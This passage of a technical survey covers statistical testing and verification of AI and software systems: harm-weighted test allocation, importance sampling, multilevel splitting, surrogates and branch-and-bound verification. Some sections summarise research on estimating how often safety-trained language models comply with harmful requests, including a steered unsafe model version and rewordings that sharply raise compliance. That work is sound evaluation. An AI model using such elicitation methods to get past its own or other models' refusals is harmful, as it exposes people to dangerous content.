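The best split is different when the tester expects no failures. The 95 per cent upper bound on expected harm is then 3.0 times the largest wᵢhᵢ/nᵢ, and this bound is lowest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢhᵢ. For the billing model, the best split is therefore 32, 32 and 36 per cent, which gives a bound of 0.0084. The 5, 23 and 72 per cent split would give 0.053 because it has so few routine tests.

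A tester can also apply harm weights to individual inputs instead of strata. Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, proposed measuring unreliability by the expected cost of failures under the operational profile. Using importance sampling, Gutjahr found the test profile that gives an unbiased estimate of this cost with the smallest variance. Let c(x) be the cost of a failure on input x, r(x) the chance of one, and g(x) the test profile. Each failure counts as c(x)π(x)/g(x), and the average square of this result is

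∫ π(x)² c(x)² r(x) / g(x) dx

This is smallest when g(x) is proportional to π(x)c(x)√r(x). For the billing model, this choice would put about 5, 21 and 74 per cent of the tests in the three strata, almost the same as before. The tester has to guess r(x), but a bad guess reduces only the precision of the estimate, as long as every input that might fail can be selected.

### Separate limits for groups

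Expected harm is an average, so a system can meet a limit on it and still be unacceptable for some people. The detector in Wiesbrock's example misses dark-skinned people on the tracks 200 times as often as light-skinned people, while its average is almost exactly at the limit. If a group makes up a share w of use, the failure rate for that group can be as high as p₀/w while the average stays within a limit of p₀. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of use, this is 100 times the limit.

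Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) report in *CUBICS* that their object detector found 65 per cent of the people in a collection of 10,000 driving photographs and the same share of those in clear daylight, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Finding all 22 would have raised the overall figure by less than 0.1 percentage points. Treating the 22 results as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 43 per cent for this group, well below the average. Results for people in the same photograph are not independent, so the true interval is probably wider. Herd and colleagues suggest testing more in such conditions or restricting use in them.

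If each group has its own failure-rate limit, each needs a minimum number of tests, however rare the group is. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 failure-free tests per group, so ten groups need 29,950. Wiesbrock's limit of one in 100 million would take about 300 million tests for each skin colour. The tester can meet these minimums first and then allocate the remaining tests in proportion to wᵢhᵢσᵢ.

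If the system has to pass in every group, each group's test can use 95 per cent confidence without correcting for multiple tests, because a system that is over the limit in even one group has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that group's test. But the developer's risk grows with the number of groups. A good system with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten.

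### Guessed severity scores

The harms of 1, 10 and 100 are guesses, but the allocation tolerates errors in them fairly well. If the tester guesses that a fraud failure does 100 units of harm and it does 10, the harm-weighted split has a standard error about 50 per cent larger than the best possible split. If the tester guesses 10 and the harm is 100, the standard error is about 60 per cent larger.

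The estimate of expected harm is much more sensitive to the harm weights. With the same failure rates, it is 0.219 if a fraud failure does 100 units of harm and 0.039 if it does 10. Testers should therefore report the failure rate for each level of severity separately, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

Many risk assessments score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. These scores are ranks, so the product can be misleading. Suppose each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase. A hazard with severity 3 and likelihood 3 scores 9, and one with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, although both have the same expected harm. Testers have to convert such scores to estimates of harm and probability before using them in the allocation formula.

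### Hazards missing from the assessment

A hazard that nobody has thought of gets no weight and no tests of its own. The tester should therefore reserve part of the budget for inputs drawn at random from the operational profile, whatever their expected harm. People need to read at least some of the resulting outputs, because an automatic check for known failures may not recognise a new one.

A small reserve of random tests reduces precision only slightly. Setting aside a tenth of the tests raises the standard error for the known risks by about 5 per cent, a fifth by 12 per cent and a half by 41 per cent. A reserve of 1,000 random tests has at least a 95 per cent chance of including any given kind of failure that occurs in at least 0.3 per cent of use. If three unexpected kinds of failure each appear exactly once in those tests, then by Turing and Good's method an estimated 0.3 per cent of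 further uses would produce a kind not yet seen. The tester should then update the risk assessment and plan a larger reserve for the next round.

The reserve will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million uses, so the tester also needs a deliberate search, for example by people who try to make the system fail. The estimate should exclude the results of this search. ISO 21448 also treats known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. Betschinske and colleagues explain that manufacturers must show that the remaining risk from the unknown ones is acceptable, and that the recommended methods include exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests.

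The right size for the reserve depends on how much harm the undiscovered hazards could do, so no formula gives it. A tenth of the budget is small enough to be a sensible minimum. A new kind of system with no record of use needs considerably more.

### For and against numerical weights

The main argument for numerical weights is that testers weight failures even when they don't choose weights. Reporting only an overall failure rate treats a fraud failure and a wrong opening time as equally harmful, which is harder to defend than weights of 100 and 1. Writing the weights down lets other people challenge them and work out how much they affect the result.

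Critics can reply that a single scale makes very different harms interchangeable. With weights of 1 and 100, a developer could offset a new failure that ruins one customer by fixing 100 failures that are each a slight nuisance. A developer who chooses the weights after seeing the results can also make a bad system look acceptable. An expected harm of 0.219 looks like a measurement, although it depends largely on opinions about how bad each failure is.

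These objections are stronger against using weights to approve a system than against using them to divide tests. A poor weight makes the estimate less precise when it is used to divide tests, but it can let a dangerous system through when it is used for approval. It is therefore better to divide tests by weight and set separate limits on the most serious failures, so that improvements elsewhere can't offset them.

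### What the standards require

*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification for AI systems in general, makes risk the main basis for choosing tests. Testers identify the risks, judge the consequences and likelihood of each, combine the two into a level of exposure, and rank the risks. They then choose treatments, such as a review of the training data or a particular type of test. Testing can't address every risk, so a treatment may also be a contingency plan or a decision to accept the risk. The clause on risk-based testing has no formula for how many tests each risk should get.

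ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI in production vehicles and includes sections on quantitative targets, qualitative arguments and the design of thresholds. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the ISO document recommends deriving the AI's safety requirements from sources that include the safety requirements already allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation.

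Werling and colleagues object that this standard assumes somebody has already converted the risk limit for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests doing this for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how. BMW measured the errors of individual components and simulated their combined effect in each hazardous situation. Its car was designed only for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so its success doesn't show that the method would work for a car that drives everywhere. Herd and colleagues doubt that a single statistical model of a whole system is usually feasible, and say that safety arguments in industry combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

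## Estimating the probability of rare failures

When a risk assessment sets a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses or fewer, estimating the failure probability by plain sampling from the operational profile is expensive. If the failure probability is p and the tester runs n tests, the standard error as a fraction of p is

√((1 − p) / (np))

For p = 0.00003, reducing the relative standard error to 10 per cent takes about 3.3 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. If each run is a simulated drive that takes a minute, one computer would need more than six years. With the zero-failure rule, 30,000 runs can show that p is below 0.0001, but a system with p = 0.00003 would fail the test 59 per cent of the time.

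### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can save most of these runs if failures are common under the test profile, g(x). The weights that correct for the change of profile come from multiplying and dividing by g(x) in the formula for the failure probability:

p = ∫ I(x) π(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [π(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

The last integral is an average over inputs drawn from g. The tester therefore draws n inputs from g, gives each failure the weight w(x) = π(x)/g(x), and divides the total weight by n. The estimate is unbiased as long as g gives some chance to every input that might fail. Its variance is

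(1/n) × ( ∫ I(x) π(x)²/g(x) dx − p² )

The variance of the estimate would be zero if g were the operational profile restricted to failures, because every draw would then fail and have the weight p. Nobody can use that profile without already knowing p, but a rough approximation to it can greatly reduce the number of tests needed.

Suppose a system has one input, which follows a standard normal distribution, and fails when that input is above 4. The failure probability p is 0.0000317, and plain sampling needs 3.2 million runs for a 10 per cent standard error. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead, about half the runs fail. The weight of a failure at x is exp(8 − 4x), so a failure at 4 counts as 0.000335 of a failure and one at 5 as 0.000006. The integral in the variance formula is 5.5p², so the variance is 4.5p²/n. About 450 runs therefore give a 10 per cent standard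 error.

Now suppose that the system also fails whenever the input is below −4. The true failure probability doubles to 0.0000633. A draw from the distribution centred on 4 falls below −4 about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs, so the tester sees the same results as before. The estimate is still about 0.0000317, half the true probability, and the reported standard error is still 10 per cent.

The estimate is still unbiased, because a failure at −4 would have a weight of 26 billion, and over endless repetitions these huge weights would bring the average up to the true probability. With 450 runs, the true standard error is about 100, far above the maximum possible probability of 1. The tester's calculated standard error is far too low because the sampled weights include none of the huge ones. If the tester knew about both regions and drew half the inputs from a distribution centred on −4, 450 runs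 in total would again be enough for a 10 per cent standard error.

### Finding failures and measuring their probability

Many tools that search for failures don't estimate their probability. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Falsification looks for any input that makes the system fail, adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, and probability estimation has to account for all failures, weighted by how likely they are. Search methods tend to converge on a single failure, which may be enough for a developer who wants something to fix.

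Even finding the most likely failure tells a tester little about the total probability of failure. Suppose a system has ten independent standard normal inputs. If it fails when the first input exceeds 4, the failure probability is 0.00003. If it instead fails when the point given by all ten inputs is more than 4 units from the origin, the probability is about 0.1. In both cases the most likely failures are 4 units from the origin and have the same probability density, but the second system fails about 3,000 times as often because its failures lie in every direction.

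### The cross-entropy method

In real systems the tester doesn't know where to centre the test profile. The cross-entropy method finds out in rounds, using a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between a car and a pedestrian. In the example with failures above 4, the score is the input itself, and the tester looks for the best centre for a normal test profile:

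1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the operational profile and keep the tenth with the highest scores, which are those above about 1.28.
2. Centre the new test profile on the average of these inputs, 1.75.
3. Draw 1,000 inputs from the new profile and keep the top tenth, now those above about 3.04. Average them using the weights π(x)/g(x), so that the result reflects how likely they are in use. The new centre is 3.32.
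4. Repeat. More than a tenth of the inputs now exceed 4, so the tester keeps all the failures, and their weighted average is 4.23.
5. Draw a fresh sample from the profile centred on 4.23 and calculate the importance sampling estimate.

The search takes 3,000 runs and the final estimate takes about 450. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between two distributions, and choosing the weighted average as the centre minimises the mismatch between the test profile and the distribution of failures.

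A test profile with a single peak can't fit two separate failure regions well. Delecki and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright while random forces push it at each of 20 time steps. The pendulum can fall left or right, and its failure probability is 0.0000196. In ten trials of 50,000 runs each, the method's estimates were on average 54 per cent too low and varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials. In the profile they plotted, the forces pushed in only one direction. Plain sampling produces about one failure in 50,000 runs on average, so its estimates were extremely erratic.

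The researchers' own method, SPAIS, lets the test profile depend on the state of the system. A neural network chooses the distribution of the next push according to the pendulum's current angle and speed. It learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so one profile covered both kinds of fall. SPAIS's estimates were on average 4 per cent too low and varied by about 6 points. The reference value came from 10 million plain runs with about 196 failures and has a standard error of 7 per cent, so the 4 per cent difference is within the noise. SPAIS also had the smallest errors on simulations of a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and an F-16 that has to pull out of a dive.

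In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) try to make failure regions easier to find. They train a neural network to map simulated outcomes onto a standard normal distribution and search there, because a simple test profile can explore that space more evenly. They count an outcome as a failure if it falls inside an ellipsoid drawn around known examples of failure. This makes runs easy to score, but a kind of failure missing from the examples may fall outside the ellipsoid and be counted as a success.

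### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting also works towards the failure region in stages, but doesn't need a formula for the test profile. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones: the chance of getting past a first threshold, the chance of getting past a second given the first, and so on. In the example with failures above 4, the tester would:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the operational profile and set the first threshold at 1.28, so that 100 inputs exceed it.
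2. Make small random changes to those 100 until there are 1,000 inputs again. Accept each change with a probability that depends on how likely the new input is in use compared with the old one, and reject any change that goes back below the threshold. The result is a sample of what inputs above 1.28 look like in use.
3. Set the next threshold so that a tenth of the new inputs exceed it, and repeat. The thresholds are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72.
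4. Stop when at least a tenth of the inputs fail. About 32 per cent of inputs above 3.72 are also above 4, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 0.000032.

This takes 4,600 runs, because each new stage keeps 100 inputs and adds 900 more. The standard error is at least 20 per cent, and somewhat higher in practice because inputs with a common ancestor resemble each other. Plain sampling would need about 800,000 runs to reach a standard error of 20 per cent.

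If the score is the distance from zero, inputs on both sides survive each stage, and splitting also finds the failures below −4. But if the score rises steadily towards 4 on the right and stays at zero on the left until the system suddenly fails at −4, all the survivors are almost certainly on the right, and the estimate is again half the true probability. Splitting therefore depends on the score rising gradually towards every kind of failure.

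*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used multilevel splitting to estimate how often language models produce extremely long answers, which are costly to run. The researchers needed inputs that could change in small steps, so they drew 200 random numbers and converted them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They scored each answer by its length and counted 20,000 tokens or more as a failure. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning effort, the intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the estimated failure probability was 0.000335 after 3,700 answers. Plain sampling would have produced about one failure in that many answers. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort failed more often, with a probability of 0.013, nearly always because it used its whole budget on hidden reasoning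 and returned no visible text.

To check the method, the researchers ran it five times on each of four easier cases. The averages all fell within the 95 per cent intervals from plain sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

These figures depend heavily on how the artificial prompts are built. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B model failed on 54.5 per cent of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on 0.9 per cent of those built from Qwen's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often a model fails in use.

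### Surrogate models that choose the next run

If each run takes a lot of time or resources, the tester can train a surrogate, a model that takes little compute, to predict which inputs will cause failures and use it to choose the next one. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a neural network surrogate on earlier results from a similar system. For each new test, their program draws a situation from real operating conditions. With probability ε, it uses that situation regardless of the prediction. Otherwise, it keeps drawing until the surrogate predicts a failure probability above a threshold. After a set number of tests, the program retrains the surrogate on the results and continues.

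The surrogate's predictions can't replace the estimate, because researchers may train the network on equal numbers of failures and successes when failures are very rare in the data. If one situation in a million fails, an output of 0.5 from this network corresponds to a failure probability of about one in a million. The tester can still get an unbiased estimate through importance sampling, because the probability of choosing each test is known. If the tester samples from all situations with probability ε, and otherwise only from the share s that the surrogate flags, a failure in a flagged situation has the weight 1/(ε + (1 − ε)/s), and a failure anywhere else has the weight 1/ε.

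The saving depends on how few failures the surrogate misses. Suppose the failure probability is 0.0001 and the surrogate flags 1 per cent of situations. Plain sampling needs a million runs for a 10 per cent standard error. With the surrogate, the tester needs:

| Share of failures in flagged situations | Runs with ε = 0.1 | Runs with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| 99 per cent | 111,000 | 40,000 |
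| 95 per cent | 510,000 | 119,000 |

With ε = 0.1, a surrogate that catches 95 per cent of failures only halves the number of runs. The failures it misses have a weight of 10, against 0.011 for those it catches, and cause almost all the variance. Unless the tester has good evidence that the surrogate misses almost nothing, it is better to make about half the draws at random. Compared with ε = 0.1, this requires 9,000 more runs if the surrogate is perfect, but nearly 400,000 fewer if it misses 5 per cent of failures.

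A surrogate can also help build the test profile. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), the profile is a copy of the language model under test, with its parameters changed to make a chosen rare output more common. Training the copy only on whether the output occurs would provide no signal until the first success. The researchers therefore train it on a smoother score that rises as the output becomes more likely, and penalise it for moving too far from the original model.

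Tests of the method covered more than 300 rare events with independently estimated probabilities, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting where the true probabilities were easiest to check, for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. After training, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95 per cent of repetitions, on average over GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check closely whether a probability is below a set limit. The tests used models that are very small by current standards because checking hundreds of estimates takes so many samples.

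### Rare outputs of language models

A language model's failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, because a given prompt causes it on few runs, or for both reasons. Most research examines variation across prompts or across runs, but not both at once.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, varied the prompt and removed the randomness from the output by looking only at the model's top choice for the next token. They tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be that top choice, using three small models and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or jumbled Python code. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as estimated from 4.3 billion plain samples, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

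Two of their methods used importance sampling, with test profiles that favoured prompts likely to produce the token. A third was designed to avoid searching for such prompts. It split the network's internal values just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combined each first part with every second part, so that 65,536 runs gave 4.3 billion artificial samples. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling. The researchers remain interested in methods that don't search, because some failures may be almost impossible to find. An extreme case is a program that scrambles its input with a good cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

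The comparison made the methods look more accurate than they would be in real use. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly to deal with estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have the true probabilities to fit. They repeated the comparison without this adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, because it never found a prompt that produced them. The method that recombined internal values overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. It treats uncorrelated parts as independent, though they may not be.

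Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the models' internal values, using a fitted distribution in place of the real one. On the one-layer and four-layer models, this was the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the method that tends to overestimate scored best, and a tester checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer that method. The true values are also uncertain for events this rare, since a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48 per cent.

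In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept each prompt fixed and sampled the output repeatedly. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests.

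To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal values, which made it more likely to comply. They mixed in some of the original model's behaviour to keep the sampling weights from becoming too large, and used the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to push the model and how much of the original to mix in. Sampling from this version and reweighting the answers gave about the same estimates as plain sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and its estimates are affected by any mistakes the automatic judge makes in deciding which answers are harmful.

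Rewording a request could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a probability of 0.19. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when users ask the same thing in their own words.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A company may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then receive a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test. For each prompt, they first estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions

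ln(−ln Q(n)) = A − B ln n

once n is large enough. The researchers estimate A and B from the ten riskiest prompts and use the line to predict Q(n) for larger n.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the formula predicts the same factor for every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in a million should then have an elicitation probability of about 10^(−2.5), or 0.003. If the second measurement had been 10^(−6.4), the prediction would be 0.0005. A small change in a few extreme prompts can therefore change the forecast by a factor of several.

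The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. To save computation, they calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28 per cent outside a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits one curve to all the prompts, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

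A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was much lower, at 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Small risks add up over many prompts, so a failure may be likely even if no single prompt looks dangerous. Besides forecasting the risk of the riskiest prompt, Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure. Their aggregate risk forecasts from tests of 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

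All these forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in the test, so they don't allow for attackers who learn what works. They also assume that the ten riskiest prompts already follow the straight line. If one prompt in a million belongs to a kind that never appeared among the 1,000 tested, the ten riskiest provide no evidence of it. The forecasts were checked over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six.

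Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their importance sampling estimates of harmful answers in general, and predicted the riskiest prompts well. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into two groups, and used the first, with 30 per cent of the rewordings, to predict the second. But this was a much easier task than forecasting a public release, because most requests would have had rewordings in both groups and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

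### Checking for missed failures

A tester who uses importance sampling should report the effective sample size, which for the failures in a run is

(Σw)² / Σw²

In the example with failures above 4, 450 runs contain about 225 failures, with an effective sample size of about 82. If a few failures have much larger weights than the rest, the effective sample size drops towards one and the estimate is unreliable. But it is calculated only from the observed weights, so it is still about 82 when the system also fails below −4, even though the estimate then misses half the failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues likewise treat effective sample size as a measure of how stable the observed weights are. They judge their method by its errors over many repeated runs, because a single run can easily miss the rare, very large errors.

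Repeating the whole procedure from different starting points shows how much the estimate depends on luck in the search. The tester should compare where the failures are as well as the estimates, because estimates can agree closely and all be wrong, as in the ten cross-entropy trials on the pendulum. If each search for the two-sided failures settles on one side at random, every run gives about half the true failure probability. But the chance that ten runs all settle on the same side is only 0.2 per cent, so comparing the locations would almost certainly reveal both sides. Repetition can't reveal a region that every search misses, for instance because the score never leads there.

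The tester can reserve some runs for plain sampling, which doesn't depend on any search. If r plain runs show no failure outside the regions the tester already knows, failures outside those regions have a total probability of at most 3.0/r, with 95 per cent confidence. The tester has to define the known regions before looking at these runs. Reserving a tenth of 450 runs gives a bound of only 0.07, which is too loose to be useful here. Showing that the missed failures add no more than 0.00003 takes 100,000 plain runs, far more than the 450 used for the known region but only about a thirtieth of the number needed to estimate everything by plain sampling.

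A check that takes fewer runs is to use a milder definition of failure, so that plain sampling becomes practical, and compare the two methods' estimates. If the tester counts any input more than 2 units from zero as a failure, 1,000 plain runs will produce about 46 failures, half of them on each side, while importance sampling centred on 4 gives about half the true rate. The discrepancy would reveal the missing region. This check doesn't work for a failure that has no milder form, and none of these checks can detect that a simulator behaves differently from the real world.

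## Testing what formal verification leaves unproved

Sampling gives only statistical evidence about untested inputs. A neural-network verifier, a program that does formal verification, can prove that every input in a region gives an acceptable output. For small networks, it can often prove this for most of the input space, so testers can concentrate on the rest.

### How a verifier bounds the output

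The verifier starts with a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each input, and calculates limits on the output. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works through the network one layer at a time. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the highest value of every input with a positive weight and the lowest value of every input with a negative weight.

These limits can be much too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. One layer calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds them to get z. Interval arithmetic gives each of y₁ and y₂ a range of −2 to 2, and so gives z a range of −4 to 4. But z equals 2x₁, so it always lies between −2 and 2.

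CROWN, a widely used method, writes each limit as a linear formula in the original inputs. In this example x₂ cancels out and the limits are exact. Real networks also contain nonlinear units, most often ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. CROWN encloses each of these between two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most 0.75(x + 1). That line is exact at both ends but 0.75 too high at x = 0, and such errors build up from layer to layer.

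If the limits are too wide to decide whether a property holds, the verifier splits the box and computes limits for each piece. Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic to check that z never exceeds 3. The upper limit for the whole box is 4, which is too high to prove this. The limit is 2 for x₁ below 0 and 3 for x₁ between 0 and 0.5, so both of those pieces are safe. For x₁ above 0.5 the limit is still 4, but splitting that piece at x₂ = 0 lowers it to 3 on both sides. Interval arithmetic therefore needs four boxes for this proof, while CROWN needs only one.

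This procedure, called branch and bound, sorts boxes into three groups. In a safe box every input meets the requirement, and in an unsafe box every input breaks it. The remaining boxes make up the unproved region. If the network sometimes fails, splitting never removes this region completely, because some boxes always contain both inputs that meet the requirement and inputs that break it.

### Bounding the failure probability

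Suppose a braking controller's only input is speed, from 0 to 80 km/h, and it fails above 53 km/h. By halving boxes, the verifier proves that speeds up to 50 km/h are safe and speeds above 55 are unsafe. If 90 per cent of use is below 50 km/h, 4 per cent between 50 and 55, and 6 per cent above 55, the failure probability is between 6 and 10 per cent. In general, if unsafe boxes hold a share u of use and unproved boxes a share v, then

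u ≤ p ≤ u + v

If the profile is right, these limits are certain and need no confidence level. They can also be updated without further proofs or tests. If traffic slows so that only 0.4 per cent of use is above 55 km/h and 0.6 per cent is between 50 and 55, the new limits are 0.4 and 1.0 per cent.

The lower limit requires every input in an unsafe box to fail, but some verifiers define "unsafe" differently. VERAPAK, described in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026), calls a region unsafe if it contains at least one failing input. For this calculation, such regions count as unproved.

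Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) turned the calculation into a practical tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. The tool repeatedly takes the unproved boxes with the largest shares of use, because settling those would narrow the limits most. It calculates output limits with CROWN, adds any decided boxes to the totals and splits the others. It chooses which input to split by quickly trying each one with interval arithmetic. The profile must have a formula for the probability of a box. Bayesian networks have one, so the profiles that Wiesbrock's software produces would in principle be suitable.

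The researchers tested the tool on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. With every input in the tested region equally likely, a desktop computer without a graphics processor gave these limits on how often three of the networks break a standard safety requirement:

| | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
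|---|---|---|---|
| Limits after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Limits after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Limits after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

The exact rates come from another tool, running on more powerful hardware.

Progress slows because the border between acceptable and unacceptable outputs has just one dimension fewer than the input space. With d inputs, halving the unproved region takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, or 16 times as many for five inputs and 256 times as many for nine. The first and third networks fit this rule well. Between one minute and one hour, their limits narrowed by a factor of 2.6, close to the fourth root of 60, or 2.8, expected from the rule. The best verifiers for ordinary yes-or-no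 proofs avoid some of this growth by splitting on whether a hidden unit is active, but Boetius and colleagues point out that the pieces are then no longer boxes, and calculating their probability takes a lot of computation.

On another benchmark, the tool checked whether networks that predict incomes above $50,000 treat men and women alike. It finished in under 30 minutes with up to seven inputs, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations. In a third test, which varied only two of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, the tool took 21 seconds on average to determine each probability. An earlier tool had needed 33 minutes on better hardware.

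Random sampling gives similar upper bounds much faster. For network 4,3, a sample of 10,000 inputs would typically put the 99.9 per cent upper bound at about 1.8 per cent, almost the same as the bound from an hour of proof. A network this small can process 10,000 inputs in well under a second. Proof is worth the extra computing if a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong bound is unacceptable, or if the limit is too low to check by plain sampling.

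### Choosing where to split

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also take the most probable unproved box first, but choose the cuts differently. They run the network on random points in the box and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. They fit a regression tree to these points, which gives a series of cuts that separate points with different outputs. They then use CROWN to try to prove each piece safe or unsafe. The random points only affect where the box is cut, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but cannot make its limits wrong.

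They compared the method with ProbStar, an earlier tool that works only on ReLU networks. The unproved share is also the gap between the upper and lower limits on the failure probability.

| Networks | Inputs | Li and colleagues: unproved share | Time | ProbStar: unproved share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from ACAS Xu | 5 | 1.5–7.6% | 47–386 s | 4.6–12.0% | 145–747 s |
| Rocket-landing controller, four tests | 9 | 8–65% | 13–34 s | 36–83% | 117–225 s |

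With nine inputs, a bound that leaves 65 per cent of use undecided helps little, and even 1.5 per cent is far too wide to support a claim of one failure in 10,000. The bounds are this wide partly because the tests stopped once no single box was too probable, whereas the method is designed to continue until the whole unproved region is small enough. For ACAS Xu, each remaining box could hold at most 0.001 per cent of use, so an unproved share of 7.6 per cent means at least 7,600 boxes remained.

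The comparison probably also overstates the method's performance. Li and colleagues chose its settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine ACAS Xu networks, the one with the narrowest limits. The basic branch-and-bound method they also ran didn't finish within two hours on any of the nine, but it always split the longest side of a box, and Boetius and colleagues had already found a better rule. The results therefore don't show which of the two newer methods is faster. The tests also used different hardware and different input distributions, with Li and colleagues assuming normally distributed inputs.

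### Sampling only the unproved region

If the system fails on a share q of the inputs in the unproved region, then

p = u + vq

The verifier and the profile supply u and v, so the tester has to estimate only q. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below p₀, the number of failure-free tests in the unproved region must be at least

n = 3.0 × v / (p₀ − u)

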